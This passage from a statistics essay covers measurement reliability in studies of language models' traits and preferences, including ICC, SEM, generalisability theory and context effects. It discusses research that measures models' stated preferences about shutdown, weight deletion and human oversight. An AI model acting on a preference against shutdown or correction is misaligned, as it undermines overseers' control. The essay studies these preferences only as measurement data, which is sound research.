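The SEM also depends on what counts as error. In the worked table it is √0.053 = 0.23 if the wording stays the same, but √0.29 = 0.54 if future users might use any similar wording. When wording, date and run all vary, a single error figure doesn't show which of them adds the most error.

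Splitting the ICC into error and spread helps to explain why two reliabilities calculated earlier for neuroticism looked so different. On a scale from 1 to 5, the figures are:

| Data | SEM | SD between models | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, repeated runs | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2,500 prompt settings | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Changing the prompt settings produced about three times as much error as repeating the prompt. The models in the second study were also more alike, but with the first study's error, reliability would still have been about 0.80. Most of the gap in reliability between the two studies therefore comes from the extra error.

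The SEM has weaknesses too. It doesn't show whether an error of 0.2 is large, because that depends on the size of the differences someone cares about. It is also close to zero for a model that gives the same number to every item, and for almost any model at temperature 0.

A pooled SEM can also hide one erratic model. If three models have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a fourth has 0.5, the pooled SEM is √[(3 × 0.01 + 0.25)/4] = 0.26, which is too high for the first three and too low for the fourth. Psychologists usually have to pool because each person takes a test only once or twice, but researchers can run a language model fifty times and calculate an SEM for that model alone.

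### Nine models and five repeats

The study by Shao and colleagues is one of the fuller applications of the ICC to models' questionnaire answers. It tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot. Each model completed seven questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English, at the default temperature. The questionnaires had 157 items in total, covering personality, moral values, thinking style, utilitarian judgement, moral disengagement (excusing one's own wrongdoing), social dominance and sadistic impulses.

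Shao and colleagues calculated ICC(3,1) for each model and language, treating items as the targets and the five repeats as the columns. They also averaged the Pearson correlations over the ten pairs of repeats. Both statistics were high for most models in both languages. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was lower but still fairly repeatable.

These results show that the models largely repeated their patterns of answers. The ICCs are high partly because the items are varied, since most models endorse fairness and reject cruelty. The questionnaires also use different answer scales, such as 1 to 5 on some and 0 to 10 on another. Shao and colleagues describe putting answers on a common scale for other analyses but not for the ICC. If they left the scales as they were, the different ranges would have increased the spread between items and probably raised the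 coefficients.

They also calculated ICCs for 20 traits and other dimensions. Several measures of extraversion and thinking style had lower values. Without SEMs, readers can't tell whether the answers on those measures were noisier or less spread out.

Missing answers are another possible cause. The models gave no valid answer to 36% of the items on one extraversion scale and 25% on the other. Shao and colleagues averaged only the valid answers, so a trait score could change between runs just because it included different items.

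In the test described earlier, a program recognised models from their answers in another language. The researchers also ran a version that used the same languages for training and testing. They trained the program on four of the five repeats and tested it on the fifth. Guessing would again be right 11% of the time.

| Information used | Same languages, held-out repeat | Trained on English, tested on Chinese | Trained on Chinese, tested on English |
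|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 81–83% | | |
| Pattern of missing answers only | 67–78% | | |
| Both | about 84% | | |
| Best result reported | about 84% | 78% | 73% |

The program's accuracy is better evidence of distinctiveness than the item-level ICC, because a pattern shared by all nine models wouldn't help the program tell them apart. Its errors don't necessarily mean that the models were erratic. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly overlapping profiles, and if the program couldn't tell those two apart and had to guess, its accuracy would drop by 11 percentage points. But recognition isn't evidence of a trait either, because a habit of choosing high numbers or declining certain questions would help the program just as much as real agreeableness.

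The items always came in the same order, but each was a separate request with no conversation history, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The high repeatability may therefore not carry over to a questionnaire completed in one conversation, where question order mattered in PERSIST.

The retry rule probably had a larger effect. The prompt told models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. When a model did, the program resent the request, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid rating. An item counted as missing only if all five attempts failed. If attempts are independent, the probabilities change as follows.

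| Chance of no rating on one attempt | Chance of a missing answer after five | Chance that two runs agree on whether it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

In the first row, two runs would agree only half the time with one attempt. With five, the model seems consistently willing to answer almost every time. In the other two rows, the rule lowers agreement below the 0.68 and 0.82 that a single attempt would give. The reported rates of missing answers, from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, therefore don't show how often the models declined on the first attempt.

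The ICC also left out every item with a missing answer in any of the five repeats. In English, 44.9% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers had no valid rating, so its English ICC can cover at most about 86 of the 157 items. A model's ratings may well be least stable on the items it sometimes declines to answer.

The comparison of wordings has a different weakness, because the April and June prompts were two months apart. Repeating the April prompt in June would have shown how much the models had changed in between. The rewording was also mild. "You are now completing" became "Please complete the following", for example, and the questionnaire items stayed the same. The results are therefore little evidence of how the ICC would change if someone paraphrased the items themselves.

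### Few models, missing scores and negative values

An ICC estimated from only a few models is very uncertain. The worked table gave a consistency ICC of 0.92 for four models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.99. To find the lower limit, the researcher divides MSB/MSE, which is 37.5, by 6.60, a value from the F distribution with 3 and 6 degrees of freedom. The result is 5.68, so the lower limit is (5.68 − 1)/(5.68 + 3 − 1) = 0.61.

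Liljequist and colleagues show that the confidence interval for an ICC of 0.80, with three measurements per target, narrows slowly as targets are added. It runs from about 0.55 to 0.94 with ten targets and from about 0.74 to 0.85 with 100. Extra runs can't make up for having few models, because the spread between models is still estimated from only a few values. With four models, an ICC of 0.80 would have an interval of 0.56 to 0.98 even with unlimited runs of each.

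Small samples also make the estimate slightly too low on average. In simulations of sports tests, *How many athletes are enough?* found a bias of about −0.05 with eight participants when the true ICC was between 0.60 and 0.80. The confidence intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

These intervals assume that the targets are a random sample from some population, but models rarely are. Researchers pick models that are popular, cheap or easy to access, and often include several from one developer. Adding two weak models can raise the ICC by widening the spread between models, and choosing closely related models can lower it, but the interval doesn't account for either effect.

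The estimated ICC is negative whenever MSB is smaller than MSW, even though a share of variance can't be negative. For example, if MSB is 0.10 and MSW is 0.15 with three repeats, the one-way ICC is −0.05/0.40 = −0.13. Liljequist and colleagues treat such values as unlucky estimates, which are most likely when there are few targets. Researchers sometimes replace them with 0, which is reasonable for a single result but biases an average over many traits upwards.

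Their equations also point to a systematic cause of negative estimates. If every model answers the same set of wordings, the numerator of the one-way formula estimates the variance between models minus the variance between wordings divided by k. Its expected value is negative when the models are very alike and the wordings shift all of them strongly. The two-way forms avoid this by accounting for the effect of wording separately.

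Refusals and errors often leave some targets with fewer scores than others. *The Chameleon's Limit* used the average number of valid samples per persona as k. The standard correction is slightly different:

k₀ = (N − Σkᵢ²/N) / (n − 1)

Here kᵢ is the number of scores for target i, and N is the total number of scores. For four models with 5, 5, 5 and 1 valid runs, the average number of runs is 4, but k₀ is (16 − 76/16)/3 = 3.75. Kolling and colleagues instead drew eight ratings at random for each item, calculated the ICC, and averaged the result over 20 draws. Both methods keep targets with some missing scores if enough remain, but Shao and colleagues' rule drops them. None of these methods can recover the ratings a model would have given on the runs where it refused.

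## How can sampling noise be told apart from a real response to context?

Suppose a model's caution score averages 3.9 when it helps with homework and 4.3 when it answers medical questions. The difference could be sampling noise, an effect of how the researcher worded the two contexts, or a real response to context. To tell these apart, the researcher needs several wordings of each context and several runs of each wording.

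### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance splits the variance of a score into two parts:

var(X) = var(E[X | context]) + E[var(X | context)]

E[X | context] is the model's true average score in one context, so the first term is the variance between contexts and the second is the average variance between runs within a context.

The observed context means contain sampling noise, as do the averages behind the intraclass correlation. With n runs per context, this noise increases the variance of the means by, on average, the within-context variance divided by n.

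Suppose a researcher tests a model in five contexts with 20 runs in each, and scores within each context have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Noise contributes 0.36/20 = 0.018 to the variance of the context means. If the observed variance of those means is 0.05, context accounts for about 0.032, a standard deviation of 0.18 points. To test for a context effect, the researcher computes the ratio F = 0.05/0.018 = 2.78. Without a context effect, F would exceed 2.47 only one time in 20, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

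With three runs per context, noise would contribute 0.36/3 = 0.12 to the observed variance, nearly four times as much as context. F would exceed 3.48 only if the observed variance were above 0.42, which would rarely happen with a true context variance of 0.032. The researcher would probably report that context made no difference.

Even 20 runs are too few to measure the effect precisely. If the five contexts are a sample from many, the 90% confidence interval for the variance between contexts is 0.002 to 0.27. With unlimited runs and the same estimate, the interval would still be 0.013 to 0.18, because there are only five contexts.

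The calculation so far ignores wording. If the researcher describes each context in only one way, any effect of that description looks like an effect of the context. A nested design, with r runs of each of w wordings within each context, solves this by applying the law twice. The noise in a context mean is then

(variance between wordings)/w + (variance between runs)/(w × r)

Suppose wordings of the same context differ with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows three ways to allocate 20 runs per context.

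| Design | Noise from wording | Noise from runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 runs | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| 4 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 20 wordings, 1 run each | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

With one wording, the expected noise exceeds the observed 0.05, so the apparent context effect could be entirely due to wording. Four wordings would leave 0.022 for context. Twenty wordings would give the least noise, but with a single run of each, the researcher can't tell how much of that noise comes from wording and how much from sampling.

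### Shuffling and simulation

The F test assumes roughly normal scores, which is doubtful for a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten. A permutation test avoids this assumption. In the first example, the researcher pools the 100 scores, shuffles the context labels among them, and recalculates the variance of the five context means. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large the variance gets when the labels mean nothing. If 310 of the shuffles reach 0.05, the p-value is 311/10,001, or about 0.03. (The real arrangement counts as one of the possible shuffles.)

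A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled units would be interchangeable without a context effect. Runs of the same wording resemble each other, so in a nested design the researcher has to shuffle whole wordings instead of individual runs, which can leave very few arrangements. Six wordings can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a comparison of two contexts with three wordings each can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10.

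Simulated data are useful for statistics that have no simple formula. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether meaningless text affects models' answers to benchmark questions. The study measured accuracy rather than character, but the statistical problem is the same. They ran each of eight models 20 times on each question alone and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.6 points.

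To estimate how much of that was noise, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by drawing both conditions from the runs without added text. The average change in these simulations was 2.2 points, and subtracting it from the observed change left 2.4 points.

Subtracting the noise from the observed change usually removes too much. If real changes have a standard deviation of 3 points and noise has one of 4, the observed changes have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. Subtracting 4 from 5 leaves 1, but subtracting the variances (25 − 16) leaves 9, whose square root is the correct 3. Average absolute changes have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that their adjusted figures aren't unbiased estimates.

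A simulation can also test whether a uniform effect of context would explain a result. GPT-5.4 changed more on questions where it had been uncertain (a correlation of 0.21). Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which the added text shifted the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount on every question. The correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04 in 200 simulations, so the text must have affected some questions more than others.

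### Correcting a correlation for noise

Because noise weakens correlations, researchers sometimes estimate what the correlation between two sets of scores would be without it. If rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the scores, the estimate is

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Suppose models' caution scores in homework and medical contexts correlate at 0.48, which suggests that the models often change rank between the two contexts. If both scores have a reliability of 0.60, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, so much of the apparent change in rank was noise.

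Zhang and colleagues used this relationship to check whether noise had hidden a real correlation behind a surprising result. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models in which questions improved or got worse was 0.00. They split each model's runs randomly into halves and measured the changes separately in each. The two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model, which gives the full data a reliability of 0.75 or more by the Spearman-Brown formula. A true correlation of 0.30 between models would therefore still have appeared as at least 0.22. The meaningless text had a repeatable effect on each model, but the questions it affected differed from model to model.

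The argument is weaker where reliability is low. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the halves correlated at only 0.22 for one model, gpt-oss-120b, which implies a reliability of 0.36.

Low reliability also makes the corrected value erratic. An observed correlation of 0.35 with two reliabilities of 0.30 gives a corrected correlation of 1.17, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which they are not when both scores use the same runs. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the correlation between GPT-5.4's uncertainty and the size of its changes was 0.66 on the log-odds scale when both were calculated from the same runs, but 0.21 when they were calculated from separate ones.

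### Five models in five contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied how context affects models' preferences. They collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the five contexts, they told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The fifth, called neutral, had only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

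The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes". The other two, which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, were more objective. Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order and context. For each question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between two contexts. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded instructions and at other temperatures.

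| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Across all five models, the share for context was also 37% (111 of 300). Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context is a systematic source of variation, while wording and temperature add only incidental noise.

### What a count of significant results measures

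With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of tests are significant when nothing has changed, so the temperature result is what chance would produce. The wording result is also close to the chance rate. If the tests were independent, chance alone would make three or more of 30 significant about 19% of the time.

A larger effect makes a significant result more likely, but so do more data. For example, if a new context raises the probability of choosing one option from 50% to 55%, a significant result is more likely with more samples.

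| Choices in each context | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99% |

The temperature tests show this problem. At temperature 0 there was one repeat instead of 20, and only one of 30 tests was significant, compared with three of 30 at temperature 0.2. Yet at temperature 0 the countries had moved an average of 0.54 places from their positions at temperature 1, compared with 0.22 places at temperature 0.2.

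Less noise also raises the number of significant results. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B choose without reasoning first, the number of significant context tests rose from 22 to 41 of 60, even though the effect itself seems to have shrunk. On the subjective questions, the model ranked richer "Global North" countries above "Global South" ones by 2.01 places more in the neutral context than in the vlog context when it reasoned first, and by 0.97 places more when it didn't. Without reasoning, its choices were more consistent when the two countries swapped positions in the prompt, so smaller shifts were easier to detect.

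This casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions, that more capable models are more sensitive to context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had significant results in 33 of 60 tests, the most of any model, and Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest, with 15. But in the second experiment, described below, the average shift in rank was about the same for Claude (2.6 places) and Llama (2.7), although 33% of Claude's shifts were significant and 12% of Llama's. Noisier answers from Llama would lower its count of significant results and inflate its average shift, so neither figure shows which model responds more to context.

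The tests also overlap because each context appears in four of the ten comparisons, so one unusual context can produce several significant results. For Llama 3.3 70B's answers about "vibes", six comparisons were significant, including all four that involved the vlog. The test can also miss real changes. Trhlik and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which in its standard form adds up the shifts over all 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Whether two shifts count as opposite depends on which country the researcher lists first in each pair.

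Effect sizes support the main conclusion, but they show a smaller gap than the counts do. On the subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B's country rankings had an average correlation of 0.924 between contexts. Based on the published figures, the correlation between the two wordings was 0.980. With 15 countries, these correlations correspond to root-mean-square shifts of about 1.7 and 0.9 places. Context therefore moved the countries about twice as far as wording did, while the counts suggest a nearly fourfold difference.

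Even that comparison depends on the changes the researchers chose. The only alternative wording was a mild one, which changed "writing" a Reddit post to "composing" one. The questionnaire studies described earlier found larger effects with more varied paraphrases. A vlog and a school essay, by contrast, are very different tasks.

### A stable order with unstable exchange rates

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as receiving $1 million, saving 100 elephants, preventing one death in South Asia, and a nuclear war. For each language model and context, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model that gives each outcome a utility, μ. A larger gap between two utilities means a more consistent preference between those outcomes.

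Each language model's rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so the correlation will be high even if similar outcomes swap ranks. Among the 14 outcomes about human life, which differ only in region and in whether they prevent a death or add a year of healthy life, the average was 0.88. Qwen's rankings of these 14 had a correlation of 0.42 between the two contexts that agreed least.

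Some of these changes matter. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, |μ(A)/μ(B)|, or how many of outcome B are worth one of outcome A. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.96 because rates can change a lot without changing the order of the outcomes.

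The ratio of 2.47 also depends on the number of contexts, since it compares the two most extreme ones. The average difference between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. If the logarithms of the rates are roughly normal, the same variability would produce a ratio of about 3.3 with ten contexts. Noise also raises the ratio. With a random error of about 20% in each estimated rate, five contexts would typically give a ratio of about 1.6 even if context had no effect. Fitting the model to simulated choices with no context effect would show how much of the 2.47 is noise.

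Exchange rates also depend on the zero point, which Trhlik and colleagues set at "no change". Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, so the rate is 2. In another context, the utility of "no change" falls by 0.5 while the other two stay the same. Resetting "no change" to zero raises the utilities to 2.5 and 1.5, so the rate falls to 1.67, although the model's preference between the two outcomes hasn't changed. This could have affected the results, because the status quo had a very low utility for Mistral Small 4 in the Reddit context. An outcome with a utility near zero can also produce very large rates, which may explain why 5% of Mistral's pairs changed by a factor of more than 155.

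Reasoning may account for much of the instability. When Qwen chose without reasoning first, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Trhlik and colleagues think reasoning amplifies the effect of context, but it also adds sampling noise.

### Earlier tests with unrelated conversations

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires in contexts that should have nothing to do with its values. The questionnaires came after conversations about chess, grammar or jokes, after Wikipedia paragraphs on musical genres, and in formats such as Python or C++ code. Conversation topic and format significantly changed the scores for every value they measured. For example, the model expressed less benevolence when the question came as C++ code than in a chat.

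In their later study, Kovač and colleagues compared the rank-order and ipsative stability of 21 models after conversations on five topics. Without a persona, the most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, kept its values in much the same order (an ipsative correlation of 0.84). When it played 60 Tolkien characters, the ranking of the characters on each value was far less stable (a rank-order correlation of 0.43). In longer conversations, the rank-order correlation fell to 0.15 while ipsative stability held up, because the characters drifted towards the same set of values.

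Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models, all now old. They compared Mixtral's correlation of 0.43 with correlations of 0.57 to 0.66 for people tested years apart, and called the models' stability subhuman. Noise lowers all of these figures. If the characters' scores from two separate conversations on the same topic correlated at only 0.60, the corrected value for Mixtral would be 0.43/0.60 = 0.72. The human figures would need the same correction, so Mixtral could end up either above or below them.

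### Three kinds of shift

A change in scores between two contexts can be shared by all models, specific to one model and repeatable, or unrepeatable. In the invented example below, a researcher measures how much more cautious four models are when answering medical questions than when helping with homework, then repeats the experiment.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
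| A | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The shared shift raises caution in medical contexts by 0.4 without changing the models' order. In both experiments, Model A rises by 0.5 more than the average and Model C by 0.5 less. These differences are model-by-context interactions, which can change the order. Model D seemed unusually responsive in the first experiment and unresponsive in the second, so there is no evidence that it differs from the average.

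Trhlik and colleagues found that, in their country rankings, all five models favoured the Global South more in the vlog context than they did on average, and the Global North more in the neutral one. In a further experiment, nine models wrote 500 texts in each context, and automatic classifiers scored the texts on 11 emotions and personality traits. On average, 40% of the variance in the mean scores came from differences between models, 40% from shifts with context that the models shared, and 20% from interaction, meaning shifts that varied by model. For anger, the interaction reached 41%.

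Those interaction figures include any noise left in the means, because the analysis had only one mean for each model and context. Comparing two halves of the 500 texts would separate that noise from a real response to context. The median difference from a reference text on the same topic was also only 0.3 percentage points, so even a large share of the variance can be a small change in behaviour.

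The experiment included a permutation test of the null hypothesis that the order of the models in one context is unrelated to their order in another. The test rejected this hypothesis for all 11 traits, which is evidence that the order partly carries over between contexts, not that context changes it.

### Adaptation or arbitrary change?

One way to read a repeatable shift that is specific to one model is that the model lacks a stable character. Kovač and colleagues took this view in 2023, arguing that it is wrong to treat a language model as an individual, because each context brings out a different perspective with its own values.

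The other reading comes from the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, who argued that people's personalities include stable "if this situation, then that behaviour" patterns. One child may be aggressive when teased by other children but not when told off by an adult, and another may do the reverse, yet both could have the same average level of aggression. On this view, differences in behaviour between situations are part of what makes each child distinctive if they recur. Model A's extra caution with medical questions could be part of its character in the same way.

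A change that recurs across runs can still be an arbitrary reaction, so recurrence alone doesn't show that the change is appropriate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, made-up words that contained no information changed each model's accuracy on much the same questions in both halves of the runs.

A better test is whether the pattern extends to new cases that share the relevant feature. If a model is more careful about medicine because mistakes there can hurt people, it should also be more careful about electrical wiring, and more careful about a drug overdose than about a vitamin. GPT-5.4's reactions to made-up words didn't extend even to a much larger amount of the same material. The changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

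Researchers should also include context changes that ought to have no effect, such as an unrelated chat about chess. Some questions have this check built in. Life expectancy doesn't depend on whether someone is writing a news article or a Reddit post, but 16 of Trhlik and colleagues' 50 comparisons on that question were significant. Adaptation to context can't easily explain these differences, though the count doesn't measure their size.

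A trait such as caution has no correct answer to check against, so the researcher needs a standard set in advance. This could be the developer's published specification, or the judgement of people who see the contexts but not the model's answers. The researcher should also write down the expected direction of each change before the test, because almost any shift can be made to sound sensible afterwards.

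The contexts also have to differ in only one respect at a time. A vlog script differs from a school essay in audience, formality and whether the writer speaks in the first person, so a difference in the model's behavior between the two doesn't show which feature it responded to.

Even then, it would be unclear whose preference the model expresses. A model that is writing a Reddit post may choose the country that it predicts a Reddit user would choose, just as a novelist gives opinions to a character. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question to future work. One test would be to ask the model for its own recommendation after it has written the post. If the recommendation matches its answer in the neutral context, the model was probably shifting its answer only to suit the voice of the post. If the answer stays shifted, the task has affected its advice to the user as well, although the model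 might also be keeping its answer consistent with the post it has just written.

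## How many questions, wordings and repeats does a dependable score need?

A trait score can change with the questions, wording, context, run and instrument (the questionnaire or type of task that produces the score). Researchers use generalisability theory to estimate how much variance comes from each source, and then to predict how reliable the score would be with, say, more questions or fewer runs. Lee Cronbach, the psychologist known for Cronbach's alpha, and three colleagues gave the first full account of the theory in a 1972 book.

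### Objects and facets

The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, the theory's name for the targets of an intraclass correlation. Here it is usually a set of models. A facet is a set of conditions that could have been different, such as the questions, wordings or runs. The researcher treats the conditions in the study as a sample from a larger set that would have done just as well, and wants scores that generalise to the whole set.

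Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. For example, five versions of the instructions are crossed with 20 questions if every question is asked with every version. Paraphrases are nested within questions, because each paraphrase belongs to only one question.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with an invented writing test, in which students write essays on several topics and several raters mark every essay. The table gives the variance components for one essay marked by one rater. The last column gives the equivalent components for a study of models, where questions replace topics and wordings replace raters.

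| Component | Variance | Equivalent in a study of models |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.25 | Some models score higher than others overall |
| Topic | 0.06 | Some questions get higher ratings from every model |
| Rater | 0.02 | Some wordings raise every model's ratings |
| Student × topic | 0.15 | Different questions put the models in different orders |
| Student × rater | 0.04 | Different wordings put the models in different orders |
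| Topic × rater | 0.00 | A wording raises the ratings on some questions, for every model |
| Everything else | 0.12 | The three-way interaction, mixed with sampling noise |

Researchers estimate the components from mean squares, as they do for the intraclass correlation, which is the case with a single facet.

### Two coefficients

Averaging over several conditions divides each component by the number of conditions it involves. Suppose each student writes on three topics and two raters mark all the essays. A hard topic lowers every student's score equally, so it doesn't affect their order. The relative error therefore includes only the components that involve students:

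Relative error = 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/(3 × 2) = 0.09

The absolute error also includes the shifts that all students share:

Absolute error = 0.09 + 0.06/3 + 0.02/2 + 0.00/(3 × 2) = 0.12

Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

Generalisability coefficient, G = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

Dependability coefficient, Φ = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68

With one facet, G is the consistency form of the intraclass correlation and Φ is the absolute-agreement form, and researchers choose between G and Φ as they would between those two forms. G suits rankings and correlations, while Φ suits a pass mark or a comparison with a score that another team got from different questions.

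Both depend on how far the researcher wants to generalise. If the three topics are the only ones of interest, they are a fixed facet, and a student's strength on those particular topics counts as part of the signal. G rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88, but the score no longer supports any claim about other topics. Using a different pair of raters for each topic, so that six raters share the marking instead of two, raises G from 0.74 to 0.76.

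The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't work for designs with two facets, such as topics and raters. When the number of topics doubles from three to six, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82. The formula halves all the error, including error from disagreements between the same two raters, which adding topics doesn't reduce.

### Five ways to ask about a preference

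Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to language models' preferences about their own situation, such as being shut down, losing their memory between conversations or working under human oversight. Earlier studies of models' preferences, including the one by Trhlik and colleagues, had reached conflicting results with different outcomes, models and methods. Hung kept the outcomes and models the same and changed only the instrument. The five instruments were:

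- a choice between two described outcomes;
- a "ramp", in which the model collects points but one option also carries a cost or benefit that increases in numbered steps, and the score is the step at which the model's choice switches;
- the same kind of ramp with the steps described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another;
- a request to predict which outcome the model is about to choose.

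Hung presented 15 outcomes to eight models using all five instruments, five times each, at temperature 1. Three models had incomplete data, so the main analysis covers the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Component | Variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Preferences the models have in common |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's distinctive preferences, whatever the instrument |
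| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Instruments that rank the outcomes differently, for all models alike |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | Distinctive preferences that change with the instrument |
| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Sampling noise |

The signal is the model-by-outcome component, the part of a model's profile that sets it apart from the others and survives a change of instrument. With i instruments and r repeats of each,

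G = 0.0279 / [0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r)]

One instrument and one repeat give 0.0279/0.5521 = 0.051. The actual design, with five of each, gives 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348. If someone repeated the study with five new instruments, the distinctive parts of the models' profiles would correlate at only about 0.35 between the two studies.

The same formula predicts the results of designs that nobody has run.

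| Instruments | Repeats | Scores per outcome | Error from instruments | Error from noise | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1963 | 0.3279 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.0393 | 0.0131 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.0393 | 0.0066 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.0196 | 0.0066 | 0.516 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.0079 | 0.0131 | 0.571 |
| 38 | 5 | 190 | 0.0052 | 0.0017 | 0.802 |

Doubling the number of repeats halves the error from noise but doesn't reduce the larger error from instruments, so G rises only from 0.348 to 0.378. Even unlimited repeats of the same five instruments could not raise G above 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393) = 0.415. Doubling the number of instruments halves both errors.

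For G to reach 0.80, a common convention for decisions about individuals, the total error has to fall to a quarter of the signal, or 0.0070. With five repeats, each instrument contributes an error of 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619 before averaging. Dividing 0.2619 by 0.0070 gives about 37.5, so 38 instruments are needed. Hung counts only four families of instrument in the published literature.

### How firm are these numbers?

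Hung's main result is that the three-way component accounts for 0.876 of the variance that distinguishes models (0.1963/(0.0279 + 0.1963)). To test whether chance could produce this share, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same set of preferences in each model. The share still averaged 0.278, because estimation error makes the instruments' results differ even when they measure the same thing. Its 95th percentile was 0.365 and its maximum 0.442, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 0.876. However, the simulated shares would be too low if the simulated models' preferences differed from one another more than real models' preferences do.

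The share stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung removed each instrument, each model, or a group of four outcomes whose scales worked differently from the rest.

The coefficient of 0.348 is less certain. Hung gives no confidence interval, but the standard one, calculated from the published components, runs from about 0.03 to 0.57. Reaching 0.80 would take 15 instruments at the upper end and several hundred at the lower end, so the best estimate, about 38, is very uncertain.

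The average also hides large differences between outcomes. Hung's separate analysis of each one gave these coefficients for five instruments and five repeats:

| Outcome | G |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.894 |
| Receiving criticism | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.624 |
| Seven others, including shutdown (0.305) | 0.092 to 0.460 |
| Weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, memory between conversations | 0 |

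The models' differences over human oversight were fairly consistent across instruments. But with five models, the interval around 0.894 is roughly 0.60 to 0.99, and 0.894 is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 15 estimates. The zeros replace negative estimates. These may occur because every model has the same strong preference, for example about the deletion of its weights, which can also produce a low intraclass correlation.

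G is low for the whole study partly because the five models were similar, with average profiles that correlated at 0.62 to 0.95. If the goal is to learn how one model ranks the outcomes, whether or not other models rank them the same way, the shared preferences count as signal too. The signal is then 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, and the error has to include the instrument-by-outcome component. With five instruments and five repeats, the same answers give a coefficient of 0.65, which is still not high but is well above 0.348.

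### What the study can't show

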